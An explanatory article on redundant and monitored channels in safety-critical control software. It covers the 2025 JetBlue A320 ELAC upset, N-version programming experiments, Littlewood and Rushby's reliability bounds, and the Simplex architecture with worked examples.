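On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose dropped. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is leading the investigation. According to its narrative, reproduced on the independent website NTSB Reports, the aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa. AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) reported that 15 people went to local hospitals.

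JetBlue's fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, recorded a "pitch fault" in the second of the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs). The autopilot stayed on throughout. JetBlue's technical staff identified the second ELAC as the cause from the flight data, and mechanics replaced it. A notice from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, relays early information from the American authorities. It describes an uncontrolled pitch-down of about 4 to 5 seconds, which "likely occurred" while one ELAC was taking over from the other.

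Airbus announced its explanation on 28 November. It had found that one type of ELAC, the ELAC B, was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software version L104. Airbus warned that, in the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. European and American regulators issued emergency directives the same day. The European directive required airlines to replace or modify each affected computer before the aircraft's next flight, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work. The fix was to return to an earlier software version, L103+.

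The Airbus notice, as quoted by AeroInside, states that L104 is vulnerable to solar flares but does not state that a flare caused this upset. The NTSB's narrative does not mention radiation. It reports that a preliminary assessment by Airbus identified a concern with the ELAC software design as "a possible contributing factor". The NTSB published a preliminary report on 29 January 2026, and its investigation was still open in August 2026.

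### Where the second channel should have helped

Radiation can corrupt a computer's data when a high-energy particle changes a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Dewi Daniels (2026), a software engineer who helped write the current standard for airborne software, discusses this in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* Airliners typically use memory that can correct such errors, but this does not protect data inside the processor. The main defense is to have several channels, since a particle strike affects only one.

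Software can add another defense. Daniels worked on the A380's landing gear system, where his team stored every critical value three times, once with all its bits inverted. If a particle changed one copy, the program could detect the difference and restore the value from the others. If an update stores a critical value only once, or uses it without comparing it with the other channel's, a single changed bit can do harm. This may explain how a software update could make an aircraft more vulnerable to a hardware event.

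Daniels suspects that something like this happened. He guesses that L104 introduced a new function that the other channel did not cross-check, and that the software did too little to protect the function's data. Neither Airbus nor the NTSB has confirmed this.

If the radiation explanation is right, the JetBlue event raises a more awkward question about paired channels than Flight 72 does, because a monitor channel ought to catch this kind of fault. A particle that corrupts one channel leaves the other with the correct value. On Flight 72, the A330's channels shared a false input and a flawed rule, so comparing them could not have shown that the command was wrong.

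The monitor channel may have caught the fault. On the A330, a pitch fault message means that the monitor channel has detected the elevator away from its expected position. If the message means the same on the A320, the comparison tripped, the other ELAC took over as designed, and the aircraft lost 100 feet in the process. The 4 to 5 seconds do not rule this out, because the nose can stay low for a while after the elevator returns to its correct position. The published information does not show whether the faulty computer moved the elevator before the changeover or the changeover itself disturbed the aircraft.

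In Airbus's worst case, however, the movement could overload the structure. The aircraft is supposed to tolerate any movement within the monitor's limits, so a slightly late comparison would not easily explain this. The worst case suggests that, with L104, some faults could avoid the comparison or do their damage before it acted. Daniels's guess could explain that, but so could other design errors.

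Airbus said about 6,000 aircraft might need the change, and Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported that fewer than 100 of them still required it once airlines had done most of the work. The fleet size is not enough to calculate a failure rate like the one for the A330 and A340, because that would require the hours these aircraft had flown with L104.

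## How much reliability a second channel adds

Suppose a command channel produces a dangerous output once in 10,000 hours, and its monitor channel misses one in 10,000 of those outputs. Multiplying the two figures gives one undetected dangerous output in 100 million hours. This is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the command channel has failed than at other times. On Qantas Flight 72, the channels shared a false input and a flawed rule, so they went wrong together. One might expect programs that share only a specification to go wrong together less often.

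### Failure rates too low to test

When failures are very rare, it takes too long to measure a pair's failure rate by running it and counting. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, or one failure every 10¹⁰ hours on average. A single copy on test would take about 1.14 million years to produce its first failure. Ten thousand copies running side by side would still take about 114 years, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

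Extrapolating from the faults that programmers find and remove does not help much. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to less than 0.001 as six bugs were found and removed. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program was reliable enough for the 10-hour flight. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs per second.

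Testers can calculate the reliability of a redundant system from the measured reliability of each version if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli give the example of three versions of a program that vote on every output, each wrong once in a million executions. With independent failures, two or more are wrong together about three times in 10¹² executions. At one execution per second, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the same three versions could fail together as often as once in 100 hours, or never.

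The impressive figure comes almost entirely from assuming that the versions fail independently, and testing cannot confirm that assumption. Suppose a single version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. That is about a thousand times more often than independence predicts, but a test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failure. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments can disprove independence for programs that fail fairly often, but cannot establish it at the failure rates aviation requires.

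### Twenty-seven versions of one program

John Knight, who later worked on the surgical kernel, and Nancy Leveson ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They tested N-version programming, in which several teams write programs from one specification and the system takes the majority answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), they describe how nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar echoes whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The problem came from an aerospace company, and the Research Triangle Institute had written a specification of it for an earlier experiment. That experiment exposed some ambiguities, so Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification.

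The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. They received 15 sets of sample data for debugging, and each program then had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set of tests, so that the testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a separate, heavily tested "gold" program. They counted a version as failing on an input if any of its 241 results differed.

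Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the observed rates, only about 126 inputs would have caused multiple failures. The hypothesis of independence was rejected at the 99% confidence level.

Results vary greatly from pair to pair. Each pair in the table has one version from Virginia and one from Irvine. The expected figures come from multiplying the two versions' failure rates.

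| Versions | Failures of each in a million inputs | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
| 7 and 12 | 71 and 427 | 0.03 | 71 |
| 3 and 22 | 2,297 and 9,656 | 22 | 52 |
| 8 and 24 | 323 and 260 | 0.08 | 0 |

Version 20 failed every time version 8 did, so it would have been useless as a backup for version 8, while version 24 would have covered all of version 8's failures. An engineer could not have known which to choose from the separate failure rates of versions 20 and 24.

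Some of the shared mistakes were simple. Programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake caused 231 failures in one version and only 37 in another because the surrounding code was different, but the first version failed on all 37 inputs that caused the second to fail.

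### The objections and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment. They called the programming process casual, the problem small and the testing inadequate. In a UCLA project that produced six programs in six languages, researchers had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance. The critics argued that a disciplined process would have eliminated most of the faults that Knight and Leveson found.

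Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answer that the UCLA project counted faults but never tested whether the programs failed independently. Faults that look unrelated, in different parts of two programs, can still make both fail on the same input. They add that the UCLA specification prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the programmers less room to differ. On the use of students, they note that one participant with more than ten years of professional experience made mistakes that coincided with those of a student with no professional experience.

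Knight and Leveson's strongest evidence is a second experiment, led by NASA's David Eckhardt, whose group included one of the critics, John Kelly. For *An Experimental Evaluation of Software Redundancy as a Strategy for Improving Reliability*, the group collected 20 programs from four universities. Knight and Leveson report that the group ran them on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

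Mark Joseph, another of the former students, argued that two versions that fail on the same input may give different wrong answers. Knight and Leveson reply that a voting system is supposed to keep working, so it has failed if most of its versions are wrong in any way. That is fair for voting systems, but an Airbus computer disconnects when its two channels disagree, even if both are wrong. For such a pair, the number of joint failures is an upper limit on the number of errors that comparing the channels would miss.

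Both experiments showed a benefit from using more than one version. In Knight and Leveson's data, a single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, while a majority vote among three failed on about 40. In the NASA data the figures were 6,000 and 200. If the versions had failed independently, the vote in Knight and Leveson's experiment would have failed on only about 1 input in a million. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modeling software design diversity*, similarly found clear evidence of some gain from diverse versions but no agreement on its size.

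### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why programmers who never meet can still write programs that fail together. For each input x, they define θ(x) as the proportion of all programmers who might have done the job whose programs would fail on x. If p is the average of θ over the inputs that occur in use, then a program picked at random fails with probability p. For two programs picked separately,

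P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

The programs are written independently, but they fail independently only if the variance is zero. This means that every input must be equally hard.

For example, suppose one program in ten fails on each of the hardest 1% of inputs, and no program fails on the rest. A single program then fails on one input in 1,000. Two programs both fail on one hard input in 100, or one input in 10,000 overall, so the second program reduces the failure rate tenfold. Multiplying the two programs' failure rates, as if they failed independently, would give one input in a million, a thousandfold reduction.

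If two teams use different methods, different inputs may be hard for each. The extra term then becomes the covariance between the two teams' difficulty across inputs, which measures how far the same inputs are hard for both. Different languages, tools or algorithms help to the extent that they make different inputs hard. This is a reason for Airbus to use dissimilar channels, but it doesn't show how much reliability they add, because nobody knows the covariance for a particular pair.

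Large language models have made extra versions easier to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with generating many versions from one specification. Eckhardt and Lee's condition applies to these versions too. If one model writes them all, its weaknesses may add to the difficulties that human programmers share.

### A second channel that may have no faults

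The experiments and Eckhardt and Lee's model concern pairs of roughly equal programs, both complex enough to contain faults. Bev Littlewood, a software reliability specialist at City University in London, became interested in a less equal pair when he helped assess the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the early 1990s. Its primary protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that every line was correct. The system had to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, where a demand is an occasion when the reactor has to shut down. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler. Either system could shut down the reactor on its own.

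Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, derive a reliability bound for such a pair. Channel A is complex and fails on a random demand with probability p_A. Channel B is so simple that it may be "perfect", meaning that it will never violate the critical safety requirements. The probability that it is not perfect is p_B.

1. The system fails only if both channels fail. This cannot happen if B is perfect, so every system failure requires that A fails and B is imperfect.
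2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails on every demand on which A fails. Then P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
3. For known values of p_A and p_B, learning that B has a fault somewhere says nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The joint probability is therefore the product, and

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000.

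With two ordinary channels, the third step is invalid, because a failure of A suggests that the demand is a hard one, which makes B more likely to fail on it too. But B's perfection is a property of the whole program, so it does not depend on how hard a particular demand is. The drawback is that p_B may be much larger than B's chance of failing on any one demand, since an imperfect program may fail very rarely. The second step ignores whatever protection such a program still gives.

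### Uncertainty about the two figures

The bound holds for known values of p_A and p_B, but assessors have only beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be linked. Suppose assessors are 99% sure that the designers understood the reactor correctly. If the designers did, p_A is 1 in 10,000 and p_B is 1 in 1,000. If they didn't, p_A is 1 in 10 and B is certain to be imperfect. The average of p_A is then about 0.0011 and the average of p_B is about 0.011, and multiplying these averages gives 0.000012. The correct method is to multiply p_A by p_B in each case and then average the products, which gives about 0.001. Multiplying the averages would therefore understate the danger by a factor of about 80.

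Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by separating out the shared causes. Let C be the assessors' probability that some misunderstanding or common mechanism defeats both channels, and assume pessimistically that the system then fails on every demand. If C accounts for all the links between the beliefs, then approximately

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are the assessors' average estimates. They consider 10⁻⁵ a plausible figure for C, 10⁻³ for P_A and 10⁻² for P_B. The total is 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands.

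C soon dominates the total. If assessors could justify 10⁻⁴ for each channel, the product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would stay near 10⁻⁵. British guidance for civil nuclear systems recommends claiming no less than 10⁻⁵ for common-cause failures, so better channels would not support a better claim there.

Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo later found a way to avoid C if confidence bounds are enough. Littlewood and Rushby summarize it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. The remaining 15% doubt is large, however, and the method does not limit how badly the system might perform if that doubt is justified.

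### Missed dangers and false alarms

A monitor can fail in two ways. It can miss a danger, which is a fault of omission, or raise an alarm when nothing is wrong, which is a fault of commission. Littlewood and Rushby analyze these separately because a monitor may be perfect in one respect and not in the other. For a monitor beside a continuously running channel,

rate of missed dangers ≤ M₁ + F_A × P_B1

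rate of false alarms ≤ M₂ + F_B2 × P_B2

F_A is the rate at which the main channel does something dangerous. P_B1 is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting danger, and P_B2 is the probability that it is imperfect at avoiding false alarms. F_B2 is the rate of false alarms if it is imperfect at avoiding them. M₁ and M₂ cover failures of anything the two channels share, such as sensors. The total risk is the sum of the two rates, each multiplied by the loss from that kind of failure.

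The example in the table assumes that the two channels share nothing. The main channel becomes dangerous once in 100,000 hours, an undetected danger counts as a loss of 1,000 units, and P_B1 and P_B2 are both 1 in 1,000.

| Arrangement | Cost of missed dangers per million hours | Cost of false alarms per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 10,000 | 0 |
| Alarm costs 1 unit; an imperfect monitor raises one every 1,000 hours | 10 | 1 |
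| Alarm costs 1,000 units; an imperfect monitor raises one every 1,000 hours | 10 | 1,000 |
| Alarm costs 1,000 units; an imperfect monitor raises one every 10 hours | 10 | 100,000 |

In the last row, the aircraft would be better off without the monitor, even though the monitor is 99.9% likely to be perfect. Realistic testing reduces this risk, because testers will soon notice a monitor that raises a false alarm every 10 hours. The main channel's low failure rate limits how often the monitor can miss a danger, but it doesn't limit false alarms. The monitor therefore needs much stronger evidence behind it when an unnecessary response would do serious harm.

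A monitor's response can be harmful, as it was on American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, in May 1997. The monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible and therefore as evidence of a faulty data bus. During a series of stalls, the aircraft really did roll that fast. The monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

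That monitor correctly applied the rule it had been given, so proving its software perfect would not have helped. Littlewood and Rushby therefore consider separately how well a rule matches the real danger. A rule may match the danger well in some situations and badly in others, so its quality is a matter of reliability rather than perfection.

Littlewood and Rushby's second example is an Airbus A340 that lost two engines on the way to London in February 2005, after two of its engine tanks ran short of fuel while other tanks had plenty. Of the two computers that controlled the pumping of fuel between tanks, the one judged healthier could not send its commands to the data bus. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the warning computer was designed to ignore that device unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think designers probably added this condition to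 prevent false alarms. The condition made the warning depend on the same mistaken judgment of the computers' health that had left the pumps without commands.

They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks. A bad distribution would show up hours before an engine tank ran low, and a false alarm would only send the pilots to their checklist. More generally, they advise designers to base a monitor's rules on the system's safety case, the written argument that the system is safe, rather than on the main program's software requirements, which that program usually meets.

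### How to justify a claim of perfection

The bound uses a probability that assessors must judge in place of a failure rate that can't be measured. The evidence for B can include a precise specification of the critical properties, a machine-checked proof that the program satisfies them, and testing without failures. A tool can also generate a monitor from formally stated rules. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of P_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a channel with this kind of support. If assessment reveals even one failure, the claim no longer holds, and they would replace the channel entirely.

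They acknowledge that audiences have been skeptical and that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. A P_B of 1 in 1,000 can be interpreted to mean that about one in 1,000 channels developed in the same way for the same problem would have a fault. Checking this directly would mean following thousands of comparable channels through long lives, which is no more practical than the tests that Butler and Finelli ruled out. A proof helps only as far as the specification is right, and the chance that the specification is wrong remains a matter of judgment.

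Butler and Finelli thought the only hope was to rewrite the failure formula in terms of quantities that moderate testing could estimate. Littlewood and Rushby partly achieve this for a special class of designs. Realistic random testing can support a figure for A down to about 10⁻⁴ per demand, but the figure for B rests mainly on analysis. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection*, a later paper by Lorenzo Strigini, David Wright and others, addresses how to support the figure for B. It also adds another use for that figure, since the chance that a single system will never fail in its lifetime is at least the chance that it is perfect.

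The argument suits a monitor that checks a few simple rules, such as the hardware unit outside a traffic-light controller. An Airbus monitor channel is a harder case because it contains its own copy of the control calculation. Littlewood and Rushby argue that the usual process for certifying aircraft software is best understood as gathering evidence of perfection, so they would not exclude a larger program on principle. But a larger program needs stronger evidence, and shared specifications and sensors still enter through M₁.

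### What aviation standards allow

Aviation standards do not let a manufacturer multiply software failure probabilities in this way. DO-178C, the current guidance for airborne software, uses levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The level determines how much evidence the developers must produce. It does not imply a failure rate, so a safety assessment cannot assign 10⁻⁹ per hour to a level A program and multiply it by another figure.

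A monitor can still justify a lower level for the function it watches. If the monitor turns every dangerous output into a loss of the function, developers may build the function to the level that its loss would require. For example, if a wrong output would be catastrophic but a loss would be only "major", the monitor has to meet level A, while the function can be built to level C, which corresponds to "major". The monitor must also detect the relevant faults under all necessary conditions, and the fault that causes the danger must not disable the monitor.

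ARP4754A, the 2010 revision of the companion guideline for developing whole aircraft systems, allows two options when two independent parts must both fail to cause a catastrophe. One part can be at level A and the other at least at level C, or both can be at level B. Revision B, published in December 2023, still expresses this credit in levels, not probabilities. Airbus does not claim a lower level for its command channel.

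Regulators have a reason to want a second channel even without a figure for how much reliability it adds. Littlewood and Rushby cite a position paper by experts from the certification authorities of Europe and the Americas, who were concerned that no amount of careful development could give enough confidence in a single complex program. They recommended diverse, redundant implementations or simple designs.

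In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case. Because they cannot do so in every case, he thinks standards are unlikely to require it, and a manufacturer that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

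## What Simplex added

The Simplex architecture lets a complex, unverified controller run a machine only while a simple, verified one could still take over and keep the machine safe. John Lehoczky, Lui Sha, Marc Bodson and Ragunathan Rajkumar developed it at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1990s. *Real-Time Fault Tolerant Computer Systems* (Lehoczky, Sha and colleagues, 1993), a yearly report to the US Navy's research office, describes pairing a complex program that performs well but is unreliable with a simple one that performs only adequately but that engineers understand and have tested well. The simple program takes over if the complex one misbehaves or brings the machine close to a state from which nothing could recover it.

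The group called this "analytic redundancy". Two components are analytically redundant if both meet the same requirements, even though their outputs differ. For example, an airliner's oxygen masks and its pressurized cabin both keep the passengers alive. *Fault Tolerant Digital Flight Control with Analytical Redundancy* (Cunningham, Carlson and Hendrick, 1977) had already applied the term to flight control, where it usually means calculating one measurement from others instead of installing a duplicate sensor.

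### Replacing control software while the plant runs

The 1993 report presents Simplex as protection against software faults in general. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) says Simplex's first purpose was to let engineers safely replace control and radar software while the system was running. The two aims fit together because newly installed software is especially likely to contain undiscovered faults.

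Sha and his coauthors describe a factory whose researchers had found a way to improve the yield and quality of its product. The researchers demonstrated the improvement in a pilot plant, but the factory never adopted it. The change needed only simple edits to several hundred lines of control code. However, the technician who wrote the code had left, and the last attempt to modify it had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars. The line manager did not want anyone to try again.

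Adding redundant computers does not solve this problem if they vote on every output. Suppose three computers run the same program and engineers upgrade one of them. The other two outvote it, so the plant gets no benefit from the upgrade. If the engineers upgrade two and the new program has a bug, the two faulty computers outvote the good one. Sha and colleagues call this the "upgrade paradox".

Simplex avoids the paradox by checking what a controller does to the plant, so a new program can give different commands from the old one. The system replaces a program in four stages:

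1. It starts the new program beside the old one.
2. It gives the new program the current inputs and monitors the commands that the program calculates, without using them.
3. It waits for those commands to settle.
4. It turns off the old program's output and turns on the new program's.

The wait matters because a controller often depends on data about the plant's recent behavior. A program that took over without this data could jolt the plant.

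*Evolving dependable real-time systems*, by Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, adds a commercial reason. Off-the-shelf components keep a system affordable, but vendors decide when to upgrade them, and some new versions will inevitably have bugs. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) likewise presents Simplex as a way to modify software safely during operation.

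### The recovery block

Brian Randell and his colleagues at Newcastle University developed a predecessor of Simplex, the recovery block, in the 1970s. A recovery block saves the program's state, runs a primary routine, and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result fails, the block restores the saved state and runs an alternate routine. In *Fault-Tolerant Software for Real-Time Applications*, Hecht adapted the idea to systems with deadlines. He wanted the alternate routine to be deliberately different from the primary routine, and the error detection to be as independent of the primary routine as possible.

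Sha's 2008 position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the recovery block with sorting. A programmer has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow, verified one. A small, verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items on a list but not add, delete or alter them. When the fast program finishes, the component checks in one pass that the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The result is correct whatever the fast program does, and would be even if a human took the fast program's place.

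This works because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it. Control commands often have no such test. Whether an elevator should move 3 degrees depends on what the aircraft will do over the next few seconds, and two good controllers may give different commands. Restoring the computer's memory also does not undo what the plant has done, as with Leveson's stepping motor.

In Sha's design, the decision module checks whether the plant will still be recoverable after a command, rather than whether the command is correct. If the plant will be recoverable, the module gives the command "the benefit of doubt". If the command might make the plant unstable, the module rejects it. This is forward recovery, in which the system allows some wrong commands and corrects their effects afterward.

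### One control cycle

A Simplex controller repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. Sensors measure the state of the plant, such as its position and speed.
2. The advanced controller calculates a command. The safety controller calculates its own.
3. The decision module works out where the advanced controller's command could take the plant before the next cycle.
4. If every state it could reach is in the recoverable region, the module sends the command to the actuator.
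5. If not, or if the command is late, the module sends the safety controller's command instead.

In the 1995 design, the advanced controller can reach the actuator only through a trusted "safety unit", which handles all its communication with the outside world. Sha and colleagues call this arrangement a necessary condition for holding the application in a safe state. The security kernel has the same requirement that nothing may bypass the check.

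The safety controller must also get enough processor time. Otherwise, an advanced controller stuck in an endless loop could prevent even a thoroughly verified safety controller from running. One remedy is to give the safety controller a higher priority, so that it interrupts the advanced controller whenever it needs to run. The designers then calculate whether every program can still meet its deadlines.

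Feiler and Li's *Consistency in Dynamic Reconfiguration* describes systems with an established "baseline" controller in addition to the new controller and the safety controller. If the new controller fails while the plant is well inside the recoverable region, the baseline controller can take over and continue normal work. Once the plant has left the region, only the safety controller is acceptable. Lehoczky's group had earlier used one simple controller for both ordinary operation and emergencies, but by 1993 it had similarly divided the two roles.

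### The recoverable region of a cart

The recoverable region is the set of plant states from which the safety controller can keep the plant safe. It is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A cart 10 meters from a wall and moving toward it at 10 meters per second is undamaged, but it will crash if its brakes need 25 meters to stop it.

Suppose the wall is at the 100-meter mark and the safety controller brakes at 2 m/s². At speed v, the cart needs v²/4 meters to stop, so its recoverable region is

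x + v²/4 ≤ 100

where x is its position. At 10 m/s, it must start braking by the 75-meter mark.

The decision module has to act earlier, because it can intervene only once every 0.1 seconds. In the worst case, the advanced controller uses that time to accelerate toward the wall at 2 m/s². The cart then travels

10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 meters

and reaches 10.2 m/s. From that speed, it needs 10.2²/4 = 26.01 meters to stop. The advanced controller may therefore keep control only up to

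100 − 1.01 − 26.01 = 72.98 meters

The table shows how this limit changes if the decision module examines the actual command instead of assuming the worst.

| Command for the next 0.1 seconds | Distance covered | Speed afterward | Distance needed to stop | Latest position for accepting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 1.01 m | 10.2 m/s | 26.01 m | 72.98 m |
| Coast | 1.00 m | 10.0 m/s | 25.00 m | 74.00 m |
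| Brake at 2 m/s² | 0.99 m | 9.8 m/s | 24.01 m | 75.00 m |

Suppose the cart is at 72.90 meters when the advanced controller commands it to accelerate. The decision module accepts the command, and 0.1 seconds later the cart is at 73.91 meters, moving at 10.2 m/s, with 26.09 meters left before the wall. Another such command would take it 1.03 meters farther and leave it needing 27.04 meters to stop, so the decision module switches to the safety controller. The cart stops at 99.92 meters, 8 centimeters from the wall.

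The decision module does not need the reason for the advanced controller's command to accelerate, and the result would have been the same if a software bug had caused it.

### Computing the region for a linear plant

The cart's region was easy to find because only one distance mattered. A plant with many interacting variables needs a more general method. Sha (2001) presented one in an article on what he called "using simplicity to control complexity". Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides that goes through the article, outlines how it works for a linear plant:

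ẋ = Ax + Bu

Here x is a list of numbers that describes the state, ẋ is its rate of change, and u is the command. The matrices A and B describe how the plant responds. The safety controller is linear too, with u = Kx, so under its control the plant follows

ẋ = (A + BK)x

The engineer first writes each limit on the plant, such as a maximum engine speed, in the form a′x ≤ 1, where a is a list of fixed numbers. The actuator's limits take the same form because the safety controller's command depends only on x. Together, the limits enclose a region with flat sides, called a polytope. With two state variables, each limit is a straight line on a graph.

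Being inside the polytope is not enough, just as being on the near side of the wall is not enough for the cart. The engineer needs a smaller region that the plant cannot leave once the safety controller is in charge. To find one, the engineer looks for a symmetric matrix P that makes x′Px positive for every state except the target, where it is zero, and that satisfies

(A + BK)′P + P(A + BK) < 0

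The inequality means that the matrix on the left is negative definite. It ensures that x′Px always falls as the plant moves under the safety controller. This makes x′Px a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps decreasing until the plant reaches its target. If x′Px starts at 1 or less, it stays below 1. The states with

x′Px ≤ 1

form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere that the plant cannot leave. The ellipsoid satisfies a limit a′x ≤ 1 everywhere if a′P⁻¹a ≤ 1. An ellipsoid that meets this condition for every limit lies inside the polytope, and the engineer can use it as the recoverable region.

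Many ellipsoids may meet the conditions, and a larger one gives the advanced controller more freedom. The conditions become linear matrix inequalities when written in terms of P⁻¹, and efficient solvers for such problems can find the largest ellipsoid that meets them all. Researchers are still working on this step, and *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) presents a way to design backup controllers with large regions for Simplex systems.

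An ellipsoid can still exclude many states from which the plant could recover. Take a safety controller that parks the cart at the 50-meter mark, using the command

u = −0.0256p − 0.19v

where p is the cart's distance past that mark. One suitable ellipse is

(p/50)² + (v/8)² ≤ 1

Inside the ellipse, the cart stays on the track between 0 and 100 meters, and the controller never commands more than 2 m/s². The left-hand side falls whenever the cart is moving, so the cart cannot leave the ellipse. At 6 m/s, the ellipse extends to the 83-meter mark, while the braking rule allows the cart to reach 91 meters. At 10 m/s, the cart is outside the ellipse wherever it is on the track. A better controller or ellipse would help, but no ellipse exactly matches the curved boundary of the cart's true region.

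### Sha's reliability model

Sha's 2001 article also asked whether a team with a fixed budget should write several versions of a program or concentrate on one. He started from three postulates. Complexity breeds bugs, the last few bugs are the hardest to remove, and all budgets are finite. He then chose a simple formula that fits the first two:

R = e^(−kCt/E)

R is the probability that a program runs for time t without failing. C is its complexity, meaning the number of cases someone has to check, which can be large even in a fast program. E is the effort spent on the program, and k is a constant. Because budgets are finite, a team that writes three versions can spend only E/3 on each.

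The table extends an exercise from *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, University of Illinois course slides based on Sha's own. One program with the whole budget fails once in 10 years on average. Every other arrangement splits the same budget equally among its programs, and the simple backup has one-tenth the complexity.

| Arrangement | Chance of failure in one year | Chance of failure in five weeks |
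|---|---|---|
| One complex version | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| Three complex versions with a majority vote | 16.7% | 0.24% |
| Three complex versions with a perfect acceptance test | 1.7% | 0.002% |
| One complex version and a simple backup, with perfect switching | 0.36% | 0.004% |

Over a year, the three-version vote does worse than the single program because each version has had too little development work. Foo reports that a single version does better nearly all the time. But over five weeks the vote does better, and by the formula it does so whenever the single program's chance of failure is below about 4%. Safety-critical systems have to be far more reliable than that, so the model by itself is a poor argument against voting. A better argument is that separately written programs failed together in experiments, which the table doesn't account for because it treats failures as independent.

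The case for a simple backup is stronger because it depends much more on the backup's low complexity than on its independence from the complex program. Even if the complex program fails every time the backup does, the system fails only as often as the backup. That is 2.0% of the time over a year and 0.2% over five weeks, about a fifth of the single program's rate. Littlewood and Rushby's bound for a possibly perfect channel also relies on one channel being simple, but it does not require a formula linking effort to failures.

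Sha's comparison depends on that formula, which he chose because it fits his postulates. He did not fit it to data from real projects. The comparison also requires a backup that is ten times simpler, a perfect acceptance test in the third row and a perfect decision module in the fourth. Sha acknowledged that independence and a perfect test are hard to achieve in practice. "Failure" also has a different meaning in the last row, because a system that has fallen back on its simple program counts as working even if it performs poorly.

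### Laboratory demonstrations

In one of the group's first experiments, the controller had to balance a rolling ball on a beam by tilting the beam. Lehoczky and colleagues found that the decision logic was very sensitive to sensor noise, especially in the ball's speed. They added an observer, a program that estimates a variable from the available measurements, which let the system run at its best over a much larger range of states. They also controlled the beam with fuzzy logic, which nobody had used for critical, unstable plants because its behavior was hard to predict. They planned to try a neural network next.

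The best-known demonstration used an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps moving its base. Sha and colleagues invited audience members to change the control software while it was running and to insert any bugs they liked. They report that the changes could improve the control but not make it worse.

A second version used three computers. One led, and the other two monitored its effect on the pendulum. If they found that the leader had broken the rules, they replaced it within twice the longest sampling period among the three computers. If that period were 20 milliseconds, for example, replacement would take at most 40. A single upgraded computer could therefore lead and improve the control, which a vote on outputs would have prevented. The Simplex group also says that the system withstood attacks by someone with full administrator privileges on one computer.

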